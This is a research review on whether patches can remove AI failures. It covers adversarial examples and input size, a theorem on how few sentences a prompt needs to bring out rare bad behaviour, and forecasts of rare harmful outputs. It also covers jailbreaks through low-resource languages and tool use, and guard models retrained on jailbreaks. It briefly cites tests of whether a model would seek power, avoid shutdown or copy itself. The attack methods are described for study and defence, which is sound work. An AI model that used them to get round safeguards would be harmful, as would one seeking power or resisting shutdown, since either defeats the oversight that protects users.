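For attackers, the cost of finding the next vulnerability matters most, and Spring leaves open whether defenders can raise it above what a vulnerability is worth. Under the *k*/*t* law, finding the next fault after *t* random tests takes about *t*/*k* more tests. With *k* = 50, that means about 20 million more after the first billion. Whether this would deter anyone depends on the price of a test and on how much better than random the attacker can do. Experiments with fuzzing, the automated testing of programs with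 generated inputs, have measured how the cost of finding the next vulnerability grows.

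## Whether larger inputs make neural networks easier to break

The estimate of 20 million tests per new fault assumes that an attacker searches at random. An attacker can often do much better against a neural network by calculating which small changes to an input would do the most damage. If this method works better on larger inputs, a larger input space could help attackers even when ordinary users notice no difference.

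An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that a network gets it wrong. Most research on adversarial examples uses image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories such as dogs and lorries. Classifiers are much simpler than chatbots, but they suit the question well because researchers can enlarge a picture without changing what it shows. A network receives a colour picture as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, and the length of the list is the *input dimension*, *d*.

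### How small changes add up

Training relies on a number called the *loss*, which is high when the network gives a wrong answer. The *gradient* is the rate at which the loss rises as each input value increases. An attacker who knows the gradient can raise every value whose increase would raise the loss and lower all the others. If each value may change by at most *ε*, the loss rises by about

*ε* × (|*g*₁| + |*g*₂| + |*g*₃| + …),

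where *g*₁ is the gradient for the first value, *g*₂ for the second, and so on for all *d* values. Every term pushes the loss upwards. With random noise of the same size, some terms would raise the loss and others would lower it, so they would mostly cancel.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, proved how this sum grows with *d* before training begins. They use the example of a single artificial neuron, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds the results. Engineers choose the starting weights at random, with a typical size of about 1/√*d*, to keep the signal about equally strong from layer to layer. The attacker therefore gets *d* contributions of about *ε*/√*d* each, or *ε* × √*d* in total. Random noise shifts the neuron's output by only about *ε*, however large *d* is.

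For example, a 32×32 colour picture has 3,072 values and a 224×224 one has 150,528, which is 49 times as many. The network's sensitivity to an attack therefore grows by a factor of √49, or 7. Suppose every weight of a neuron has size exactly 1/√*d*, where *d* is the number of values in the picture, and an attacker may change each value by 0.01. The attack then shifts the neuron's output by 0.55 for the small picture and 3.9 for the large one, while random noise, such as a camera's, shifts it by about 0.01 in both cases.

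The theorem extends this result to deep networks built from standard layers, and the arrangement of the layers makes almost no difference. The proof assumes random, independent weights, which networks have only at the start of training. It also doesn't cover networks whose connections skip layers, which include most modern language models.

### What training changes

To test whether the growth persists after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They enlarged the photographs from 32 pixels on each side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, which added no information. They then trained separate networks for each size, all with the same number of parameters. After ordinary training, the gradients still grew in proportion to √*d* and the networks became more vulnerable, although accuracy on unaltered pictures did not depend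 on size.

The results changed with *adversarial training*, in which the network also learns from attacked pictures. This is probably the closest thing image research has to a patch. As the training got stronger, the effect of size shrank and eventually disappeared. Accuracy hardly fell until that effect was nearly gone.

Copied pixels are an easy case, since the network only has to learn to ignore the duplication. The team repeated the experiment with about 80,000 real photographs, each 256 by 256 pixels, and shrunken copies of them. Vulnerability again rose with image size. However, adversarially trained networks balanced accuracy and robustness better on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones. A larger picture gives an attacker more values to change but also gives the network more information.

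The repair may not extend far beyond the training pictures. During training, the gradients shrank on those pictures but grew on new ones, and the gap between the two widened in proportion to √*d*. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that a network tends to return to its original sensitivity away from its training examples. A patch trained on reported failures might similarly become less effective as inputs become less like the reported ones.

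### Later measurements

The relation is less simple than √*d* suggests. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019) resized pictures from CIFAR-10 and two collections of digits, then tried several kinds of attack. Larger pictures were generally easier to attack, but under every attack except one, the networks also did worse on the smallest pictures. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell at those sizes too, so the researchers suspect that networks memorise their training examples when the pictures contain too little detail.

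Sun and colleagues also found that robustness fell when a network had to distinguish more categories. This fits the argument from reliability theory that the number of different things a system has to do matters more than the number of possible inputs, though robustness is not a count of faults. Adding ordinary training pictures made networks less robust at first and helped only once there were very many, so a developer who adds a modest amount of data to fix one problem could make another worse.

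When a chatbot reads web pages or files, an attacker may control only part of the input. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) let an attacker change only a randomly chosen share *s* of a picture's values. The attacker's success depended only on *ε* × *s* when the limit *ε* applied to each value separately, and on *ε* × √*s* when it applied to the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). An attacker who controls a quarter of the values therefore needs four times the change per value under the first limit, or twice the overall change under the second, to succeed as often as one who controls them all.

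In tests on 224×224 photographs, attacks succeeded markedly less often only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the input values (some 15,000). This threshold can't be universal, since halving *ε* has the same effect as halving *s* in the formula. A real attacker might also need fewer values, because they would choose which ones to change more carefully. The same formula follows from a purely linear classifier, which supports the view that networks are vulnerable because they respond to small changes in a nearly linear way.

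In the largest of these studies, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (June 2026), Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues shrank high-resolution pictures to four sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels on each side. They used 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds, 15,000 of food, and 17,411 AI-generated pictures for which the network had to identify the generator. For each size and collection, they trained four network designs, each with no defence and with each of three defences, making 192 networks in all. They then measured how large a change was needed to fool each network on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly.

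The table below shows results for the network that was hardest to fool at each size. It gives the typical change per value as a percentage of the full brightness range, converted from the study's mean squared changes.

| Pictures | Change needed at 64×64 | Change needed at 400×400 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 2.6% | 0.66% | 3.9 times |
| Food | 1.8% | 0.75% | 2.4 times |
| AI-generated | 0.84% | 0.18% | 4.7 times |

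The larger pictures have 39 times as many values, so the √*d* rule predicts about a 6.2-fold fall. The smaller falls in the table are expected because all but one of these networks had undergone adversarial training. Among undefended networks, the falls on the food and AI-generated pictures ranged from 2.6-fold to 11.5-fold. The claim that larger inputs make networks easier to break is therefore well supported, but √*d* is only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

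A good defence can outweigh the effect of size. On the food photographs, one design (ResNet-50) with adversarial training needed about twice as large a change per value at 400×400 as the same design without it at 64×64. On the AI-generated pictures, however, the defended network at the larger size was more than five times easier to fool. The study also found that attackers could choose which wrong answer they got, though at 400×400 this took on average between 1.5 and 2 times as large a change per value as causing any error.

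### Geometry or design

Researchers still disagree about why input size matters, and the answer affects whether a patch could ever remove the weakness. One geometric explanation is that, in a cube with very many dimensions, almost every point in a region that fills less than half of the cube lies close to the region's edge. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues recount that Shafahi and others used this fact to prove that adversarial examples are unavoidable even for a perfect classifier, if the pictures in each category are spread fairly evenly through the space. Pal and others later showed that a robust classifier can exist if each category occupies a tiny volume and the categories are far enough apart.

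The 2026 team estimated those volumes by drawing the smallest possible box around the pictures in each category. The boxes' volumes shrank at least exponentially as the dimension grew. With volumes that small, the formula in the inevitability proof gives a probability below zero, so it implies nothing about real pictures. The estimates are rough because they relied on at least 30,000 pictures per category, mostly altered copies of a few hundred originals. They also don't show that the categories are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist.

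Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attribute the problem to the networks. Their theorem makes no assumption about the pictures, and they suspect that fixing the problem will require new designs. The linear formula that Godfrey and colleagues found fits this explanation better than the geometric one. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave the question open, because high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real pictures and the design of networks could all contribute. If the networks are the cause, better designs or training could in principle fix the problem, whereas no patch could fix it if the cause is purely geometric.

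### Rare behaviour in language models

These results do not carry over directly to text, because an attacker can't change a word by 1% the way they can change a pixel value. But an attacker can write more words, and *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves a result about how many an attack needs.

They treat a language model as a mixture of two components, one well behaved and one badly behaved. Before the model reads any prompt, the bad component has weight *α* and the good one has weight 1 − *α*. A prompt shifts these weights in the same way that evidence shifts a belief under Bayes' rule:

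new odds of the bad component = *α*/(1 − *α*) × *P*₋(prompt)/*P*₊(prompt).

Here *P*₋(prompt) is the probability that the bad component would produce the prompt, and *P*₊(prompt) is the same probability for the good component. A prompt that is much more typical of the bad component therefore gives that component more weight, which makes the model's next sentence more likely to be bad.

Suppose that each sentence of such text multiplies the odds by e^*β*, where *β* measures how easy the two components are to tell apart. After *n* sentences, the odds are about *α* × e^(*βn*). They become even when

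*n* = log(1/*α*)/*β*.

The theorem adds a few sentences to this length if the model has to match the bad component very closely. What matters is the logarithm, because it means that very rare behaviour needs only a slightly longer prompt. With an invented *β* of 2, each sentence multiplies the odds by about 7.4, which gives these lengths:

| Initial weight of the bad component | Sentences needed for even odds |
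|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.5 |
| 1 in a million | 6.9 |
| 1 in a billion | 10.4 |
| 1 in a trillion | 13.8 |

Suppose a patch reduces the weight *α* from one in a million to one in a billion. Ordinary users, whose prompts don't favour the bad component, will see the behaviour about a thousand times less often, but an attacker only has to write about 3.5 more sentences to trigger it. Under the theorem's assumptions, an attacker can still reach the behaviour unless the patch reduces *α* to exactly zero.

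The paper applies the same reasoning to other fixes. If the developer adds a system prompt, the length of text the attacker needs grows in proportion to the prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's own good replies count as evidence for the good component, so the attacker has to write more to overcome them. If the developer has the model write *N* replies and shows only the best, the attacker needs log(*N*)/*β* more sentences. With *β* = 2, choosing from 1,000 replies adds only about 3.5 sentences and takes a thousand times as much computation.

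A patch could make an attack easier if it raises *β* while lowering *α*. For example, if it reduces a behaviour's probability from one in a million to one in a trillion but raises *β* from 2 to 6, the required length falls from 6.9 sentences to 4.6. Wolf and colleagues estimated that *β* was five times higher in a model with post-training than in the same model without it. They offer this only as a conjecture about what post-training does.

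They tested the theory on Llama 2, a family of models from Meta whose parameters are public. No one can extract the two components from a real model, so they trained a copy of the 13-billion-parameter chat model to behave badly and used its text as prompts. For two behaviours, disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, they estimated log(1/*α*) at 18 to 30 and *β* at 5 to 20, which implies prompt lengths of one to six sentences. They estimated that three sentences would make the model disagreeable, and it took about that many. The default system prompt delayed this by roughly one sentence. The experiment supports the mechanism, but only for an old model and two behaviours much milder than the ones developers work hardest to prevent.

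### Replies to the theorem

Proving that a prompt exists doesn't show that an attacker can find it. The proof builds the prompt by sampling text from the model's bad component, which outsiders cannot reach. But Wolf and colleagues also prove that most samples from that component will work if they are long enough, and their badly behaved copy of the model was a good enough substitute for the component. An attacker who can't copy the model would need another source of suitable text. The theorem gives upper limits on the prompt length needed, so shorter prompts may also work.

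Real models also have a limit on how much they can read. If *β* is 2 and the limit is 50 sentences, no prompt can bring out a behaviour with a weight below about 1 in 10^43. Wolf and colleagues accept that limiting prompt length could be a safeguard in theory. In practice the limit would have to be very strict, because they estimated that a prompt needs only a few sentences to bring out a behaviour. A chatbot that accepts a 300-page contract has to allow thousands of sentences.

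A more serious objection is that *β* may not stay above a fixed value as the prompt gets longer. A developer could train a model on conversations where the model replies well to hostile text from the user. Hostile text would then be normal for the good component too, so it would no longer be strong evidence for the bad one, and *β* would fall. Halving *β* doubles the prompt length an attacker needs. For a one-in-a-million behaviour, making it another million times rarer would have the same effect. The theorem is therefore a better argument against patches that only reduce how often a behaviour occurs than against patches in general.

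The theorem also applies only to the model itself, not to a system that adds a separate guard model. Picking the best of *N* replies still means sending one of them, whereas a guard model can block them all. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) extends the analysis to this case. It argues that systems still have structural limits when they combine filters that have limited computing power with post-training that makes outputs rarer without ruling any out. Developers have to test a particular guard model to find out how often it fails, because a general limit doesn't give that rate.

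Other recent theory is also discouraging about perfect safety, but offers less on how good an imperfect system can be. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) includes a proof that no single setting of a model's parameters can meet exact requirements on both harmful and harmless inputs. The proof assumes that the model's response is a mathematical function so smooth that its values in one small region determine its values everywhere. Behaving exactly as required on harmful inputs therefore fixes the model's behaviour on harmless ones too, and that behaviour will be wrong if the requirements differ. The proof rules out only meeting both requirements exactly, so it matters little to a developer who would accept coming very close. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model theory, treats the possibility of robust alignment as an open problem and calls current methods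 "empirically effective but theoretically fragile".

### Failing neighbours and separate faults

Even if every input is close to one that fails, a network with larger inputs need not have more faults to patch. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) gives an extreme example by proving that the set of prompts that defeat a system is either empty or infinite. If there were a longest such prompt, an attacker could add harmless text that the system ignores and get a longer one that still works. The proof requires unlimited prompt length, and the extra prompts all exploit the original weakness.

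As pictures get larger, the number of possible small changes also grows much faster than a network's vulnerability. Suppose each value in a picture can stay the same or move one step up or down on a 256-level brightness scale. A 64×64 colour picture then has about 10^5,900 near neighbours, and a 400×400 one has about 10^229,000. In the June 2026 study, the change needed to fool the hardest network shrank by a factor of less than five between those sizes. There is also good evidence that many adversarial examples have a common cause. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the average size of a network's gradients predicted its vulnerability almost perfectly, and that training against one kind of small change also protected against another. According to Godfrey and colleagues, inputs altered by such calculated changes are only a narrow class of those that make networks fail.

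For text, Wolf and colleagues' argument gives a reason to expect longer inputs to expose more bad behaviours, but far fewer than the growth in the number of possible prompts would suggest. A prompt of *n* sentences can bring out any behaviour whose initial weight is above about e^(−*βn*). To illustrate with assumptions that are not from their paper, suppose each thousandfold range of rarity contains ten bad behaviours, all with *β* = 2. Prompts of 20 sentences could then bring out about 58 behaviours, and prompts of 40 sentences about 116. In this example, doubling the length doubles the number of behaviours but squares the number of possible prompts.

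Nobody has measured how bad behaviours are distributed, and these 116 may not be separate faults. If they all depend on the model's tendency to continue in the style of whatever it reads, a patch that weakened this tendency would prevent many of them at once. Ordinary users could also encounter far fewer than 116, since they rarely write 40 sentences in the style of a badly behaved model.

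## Experiments on how many failures more use reveals

A failure that occurs in one use in a million has a 0.1% chance of appearing in 1,000 test queries and a 99.995% chance of appearing in ten million uses. A developer who sees no failures in 1,000 queries has therefore learned little about how many will appear with wider use. If the true failure rate were 0.3%, about one in twenty such tests would still find no failures, and ten million uses would then produce about 30,000.

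Testing at the scale of real use is usually too expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to predict rare failures from small tests.

### Forecasting from a small test

A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so a query it refuses today may get a harmful answer on the 5,000th attempt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that a single answer to it shows a particular bad behaviour. Measuring this probability shows how close each query came to producing the behaviour, whereas a pass-or-fail test can't distinguish a query that produces it one time in 100 from one that produces it one time in a billion.

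Most of the risk comes from the few worst queries. Let *p*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds, which is roughly what to expect from the worst of *n* queries. A small test can't measure *p*(*n*) directly for a large *n*, so Jones and colleagues turn to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three standard patterns. They assume the one called Gumbel and convert each probability to a score,

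*ψ* = −log(−log *p*).

If the assumption holds, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above *ψ* falls along a straight line for high scores. Setting that share to 1/*n* gives

log(1/*n*) = *a* × *ψ*(*n*) + *b*.

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger *n*. Converted back to probabilities, the line becomes

−log *p*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*c*),

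where *C* and *c* are positive constants that depend on *a* and *b*. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the logarithm by the same proportion. Suppose, for example, that the worst of 100 queries succeeds one time in a million and the worst of 1,000 succeeds one time in 10,000. The formula then gives these forecasts:

| Number of queries | Success rate of the worst one |
|---|---|
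| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

A tester who tried each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failure. But among 100,000 users asking similar things, at least one would probably have a query that produces a failure if repeated about 60 times.

The team tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both without post-training. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances that asked how to make the substance. The team used samples of 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability that a model would output one particular harmful sentence.

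The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Since 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have been very far off. The forecasts underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve, and an underestimate is the worse mistake for a developer deciding whether to release a model. Forecasts of how often especially bad queries would appear were more accurate, off by a factor of six or seven on average, while the bell curve was off by a factor of thousands.

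Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of up to 500,000 queries would get the harmful sentence. This chance can be high even when no single query is likely to succeed, because many small probabilities add up. With 1,000 test queries, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

A model can give harmful instructions in many ways that one fixed sentence doesn't represent well, so in a smaller experiment the team sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The average forecast error fell to a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the worst query would succeed more than half the time. This is probably the most encouraging result in the paper, although it covers only one model.

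The method also worked on behaviour that no user was trying to provoke. The team wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then used multiple-choice questions to test whether it would seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for forecasts based on the bell curve. The errors rose to 14 and 18 points respectively when none of the tested prompts had made the bad choice the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it does in a real job.

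The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test. A popular chatbot receives billions of queries a day, so forecasting a day's use from 1,000 test queries means extrapolating over six orders of magnitude instead of three. Jones and colleagues think this needs only slightly more extrapolation on their logarithmic plot. That seems optimistic, because in one of their experiments the forecasts tended to be too high, and more so the further they extrapolated.

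The researchers also acknowledge that the test queries and the later ones came from the same source, and that their simulated attackers did not adapt. Each forecast concerns one behaviour that they chose in advance, and all 100,000 queries about a substance might succeed because of the same weakness. So the method predicts when a known kind of failure will appear, but it can't estimate how many unknown kinds there are.

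### The same question asked 10,000 times

Jones and colleagues avoided sampling whole answers in most of their tests because rare answers take so many samples to find. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much such sampling reveals. They gave five small models with public parameters 313 plainly harmful requests from a standard collection, with no jailbreak added. For each request, they compared a single answer, built from the most likely word at each step, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

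| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model judged which answers were harmful, and small errors in its judgments can change the results a lot. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those mistakes alone would make about 63% of requests appear to have a harmful answer. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests false alarms were rarer than that, at least for that model's refusals. The models tested were also small and ran without a guard model, so the percentages are weak evidence about a leading commercial chatbot.

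Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is slow, and Angell and colleagues developed a cheaper estimate. They alter the model's internal signals to make an unsafe copy that refuses less often. They then sample *k* answers from the copy and correct for how unlikely the original would be to write each one:

estimated probability = (1/*k*) × the sum of *h*(*x*) × *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) over the sampled answers *x*.

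Here *h*(*x*) is 1 if the judge considers the answer harmful and 0 otherwise, *P*(*x*) is the probability that the original model would write it, and *Q*(*x*) is the probability that the copy would. If half of the copy's answers are harmful and the original is 10,000 times less likely to write each of those, the estimate is 1 in 20,000. Statisticians call this method *importance sampling*. It becomes unreliable if the copy differs too much from the original, because a few answers with a very large *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) then make up most of the sum. The team therefore blends the two models and uses a tenth of the requests to choose a blend that keeps the error low.

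With 1,000 samples per request, most of the method's estimates for the 313 requests agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and it could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling for flattery and made-up facts, though each test used only 20 questions.

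The comparison left out requests for which ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, and ordinary sampling is imprecise for rare answers. If it finds 10 harmful answers in 10,000, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 18 in 10,000. The paper also estimates one rate at 5 in a trillion, which is too low for anyone to check by sampling. Since the method needs the model's parameters, outsiders can't use it on a closed commercial model.

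Angell and colleagues then tested how much the wording of a request matters by having another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, which gave 7,725 queries. The rewordings were not meant as attacks and mostly kept the original meaning, yet they often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability for Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. For 100 of the requests, the team sampled 100 answers to each original and 100 to its worst rewording. The share of requests with a harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

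Part of this rise comes from picking the worst of 25. Still, the rise shows that a test with one wording per request can miss a failure that users would soon find, because they phrase things differently. The rewordings add thousands of failing inputs but no new requests, so they probably expose few new faults. A patch that blocked only the reported wording would leave most of these inputs still failing.

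The 7,725 queries also served to test a forecast. The team used 30% of them to predict the worst of the rest. If *F*(*τ*) is the share of tested queries whose harm probability is at most *τ*, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds *τ* is

1 − *F*(*τ*)^*n*.

The predictions matched well, but the test was easy. With a random split, nearly every request would have had rewordings in both parts, and the second part was only 2.3 times as large as the first.

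### What the next vulnerability costs

Security researchers can count separate faults more easily than chatbot researchers can, because a conventional program's faults sit in particular pieces of code. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how the number of discoveries grows with effort. They used two popular fuzzers, which generate inputs partly at random and keep the ones that reach new code. The fuzzers ran on nearly 300 open-source programs for a total of over four years of processor time. Of these programs, 263 came from Google's testing service for open-source software, and 25 came from a test set of programs that each have at least one known vulnerability.

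Each time the number of machines doubled, the fuzzer found about the same number of additional vulnerabilities in a fixed time. If each doubling reveals one more vulnerability, finding ten more takes about 1,000 times as many machines. Finding the same vulnerabilities faster takes far fewer extra machines. With 512 machines, the fuzzer would need less than a minute to crash as many programs as one machine crashed in almost six hours.

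The assumptions behind the *k*/*t* law explain both results. Finding a particular fault takes a fixed number of inputs on average, so doubling the speed halves the wait. New discoveries must come from increasingly rare faults, and if these are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale of rarity, each doubling reveals the same number of them. In Böhme and Falk's simulations, the pattern appeared with 1,000 faults spread in this way but not with a single fault. It would also not appear if every fault were equally easy to trigger.

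Any fault the developer leaves unpatched therefore helps an attacker who starts later. The developer may have spent months finding it, but an attacker with ten times the computing power can find it again in a tenth of the time. If the developer fixes everything it finds, the attacker has to find a new fault, which takes exponentially more computing power.

Böhme and Falk simulated thousands of machines instead of running them. They recorded when each discovery happened on one machine and divided the times by the number of machines they wanted to simulate, so six hours on one machine became 45 minutes on eight. This assumes that machines share every useful input instantly and without overhead. In a preliminary trial with up to 32 fuzzers running at once, fuzzers that did not share inputs reached little more code than ones with no feedback. Making the same discoveries in the same time would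 therefore probably take more machines than the simulation suggests.

Some programs also departed from the pattern. In three of six programs that the team tested for longer, the number of useful inputs found grew more slowly than the law implies. In libxml2, a library for reading XML files, the amount of code reached suddenly jumped, and runs of 90 days showed two phases of steady growth, perhaps because the fuzzer had got into a part of the program that it could not reach before. Cornelius Aschermann, responding to the paper, pointed out that better ways of generating inputs can also reduce the amount of testing needed by orders of magnitude.

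### When the input space widens

In all of these experiments, the system stayed the same and the queries came from a fixed source. The results are good evidence of how the number of failures found grows with the amount of use under those conditions. They can't show what happens when a system starts accepting new kinds of input, or when people who search for failures learn from their attempts. To study new kinds of input, researchers have to compare a model's failure rate with and without an addition, such as a longer document or a set of tools.

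**Languages.** A chatbot that accepts any text can already receive every language, so using it in a new language adds to the inputs people send without adding to the possible inputs. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English prompts into languages with little training data. The share that got past a widely used model's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a much smaller gap for Llama-3.1-8B, which gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts and 35 unsafe answers (9.3%) to 375 prompts in five other languages. Better multilingual training may explain some of the difference, but the experiments also used different models and tests.

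Newer comparisons of many models show a modest effect, which is sometimes reversed. Naphade and colleagues (2026), in *AIR-BENCH Live*, scored 14 models from 0 to 1 on how reliably they refused harmful requests, first in English alone and then across English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. The developers' filters blocked every prompt to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so both scored 1 each time. The other 12 models' scores fell by about 0.03 on average when the other languages were included. Seven of them scored lower, two scored the same and three scored slightly higher.

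In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million responses in ten languages. Of the 61 model configurations they tested, 22 failed most often in English. Sixteen of those were versions of xAI's Grok, which gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The researchers found that Grok's failures to understand the Bengali prompts explained very little of the gap.

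Zhang and colleagues also found that models that refuse one kind of harmful request generally refuse the others. They infer that refusal works mainly through one shared mechanism, in which case one patch could fix failures across many subjects. That is plausible, but the pattern comes from comparing different models, so it would also appear if some companies trained more carefully on every subject. The pattern was weaker in a second set of prompts, only just above the researchers' threshold.

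An average can also hide a lot of change in individual answers. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, gave ten models the same prompts in 12 South Asian languages and found that safety judgments agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time. If this means all 12 languages had to agree, the figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because it would result if each language independently departed from the usual judgment about 16% of the time. Some of the disagreements were refusals of harmless prompts. Even so, a developer who confirms a patch only in English can't assume it works in the other languages.

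*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) measures how input length affects accuracy on ordinary, non-adversarial questions about documents. Of 26 models tested with both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens of text, all but one became less accurate with the longer text. The exception did so poorly at both lengths that its small gain was probably noise. The error rate of the best model, DeepSeek V3.1, roughly doubled, from 4.5% to 9.6%, while the number of possible inputs, assuming a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, rose from 10^160,000 to 10^640,000.

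Longer inputs affect guard models more. *LongGuard* (2026) reports that their detection of unsafe text fell by about 50% on average between inputs of 250 and 32,000 words, while their recognition of safe text hardly changed. Most of the drop came from dilution, meaning that the unsafe passage made up a smaller share of the text. When the researchers repeated the passage throughout the long input, the guard models detected it much more often. Because most of the loss has a common cause, a single change might restore detection at every length.

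For models that carry out tasks, the effect of longer inputs on refusals is harder to predict. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) found that performance had dropped sharply by the time inputs reached about 100,000 tokens, even in models built to accept over a million, but that refusal rates could rise or fall. A model that refuses more often isn't necessarily safer, since it may be refusing because it has lost track of the task.

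Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) provide the cleanest comparison in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*. They gave 11 models harmful requests that came with a picture, first without tools and then with four tools, including one for zooming in and one for reading text. Every model refused less often with tools on all three sets of requests. The average failure rate rose from 32.3% to 38.0%, with increases ranging from 2.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo.

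The team then looked only at requests that a model had refused without tools. When the model had tools but didn't call any, it almost never failed, and failures rose steadily with one, two and three or more calls. This doesn't prove that extra calls cause failures, because a model that is going to refuse doesn't need to keep calling tools. But another test supports the idea that using a tool matters more than what it returns. When Takehi and colleagues replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original picture, the failure rate was 34.2%, against 34.0% with the real tool.

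They suspect that the tool results obscure the harmful request. Repeating the request and picture just before the final answer reduced failures in every model they tested, by 7.6% on average. Here too, one weakness seems to account for failures on many different requests, though the fix prevented only some of them.

Tools also give a model a new way to fail, because the model can then act as well as answer. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared models' chat answers with their tool calls on 2,304 prompts and found that refusals in chat poorly predicted safety in tool calls. In some cases, models took the unsafe action for 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that models wrote a refusal alongside 33.6% of their harmful tool calls.

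A model can look safer than others because it rarely uses its tools. In *Mind the GAP* (2026), Claude behaved safely in 80% of cases under neutral instructions, but it made no tool calls in 74% of all cases. Among cases with at least one call, Claude behaved safely in 24%, and the six models tested ranged from 11% to 24%.

Unsafe answers and unsafe actions may come from the same fault in some models but not in others. In a small pilot for *Before Retrieval Begins*, researchers trained models further on examples of written refusals without tool calls. Some then made fewer harmful tool calls and still handled harmless requests properly, but the training did not carry over cleanly in every model.

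## Laboratory tests of patches

A good patch should also prevent failures that nobody has reported. Researchers can test this by adapting a defence to a few failures and then trying different ones. They also have to try harmless requests, because a defence that blocks everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

Most of these experiments retrain a guard model, which takes fairly little computation because guard models are much smaller than the chatbots they protect. The chatbot still has its weakness, so the patch works only as long as the guard model detects the inputs that exploit that weakness.

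### What a guard model learns from one jailbreak

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, built the first benchmark for this approach. For each of six known jailbreak strategies, they prepared three sets of attacks, using 100 harmful requests per set, with no request in more than one set. The defence could learn from a few successful attacks in the first set. The second set applied the same strategy to new requests. The third used a changed version of the strategy, such as an attacker might try once the original stopped working.

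To get more training data from each example, the team gave it to a language model and asked for similar attacks with other harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts per strategy. They then retrained a guard model, Meta's Llama Guard 2, on these variants and an equal number of harmless prompts. The guard model protected three chatbot models, including GPT-4o.

After the guard model learned from one example of each strategy, the success rate of attacks fell by an average of 99.6% for the same strategies and 93.6% for the changed versions. If 1,000 attacks of each type had succeeded before the patch, about 4 using the same strategies and 64 using the changed versions would have succeeded after it. The test attacks asked for different harmful things from the examples, so the guard model had clearly learned more than the reported prompts. This is good evidence that one patch can remove most of a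 fault. But the changed versions belonged to the same six strategies, so the experiment can't show how well the patch would work against a seventh.

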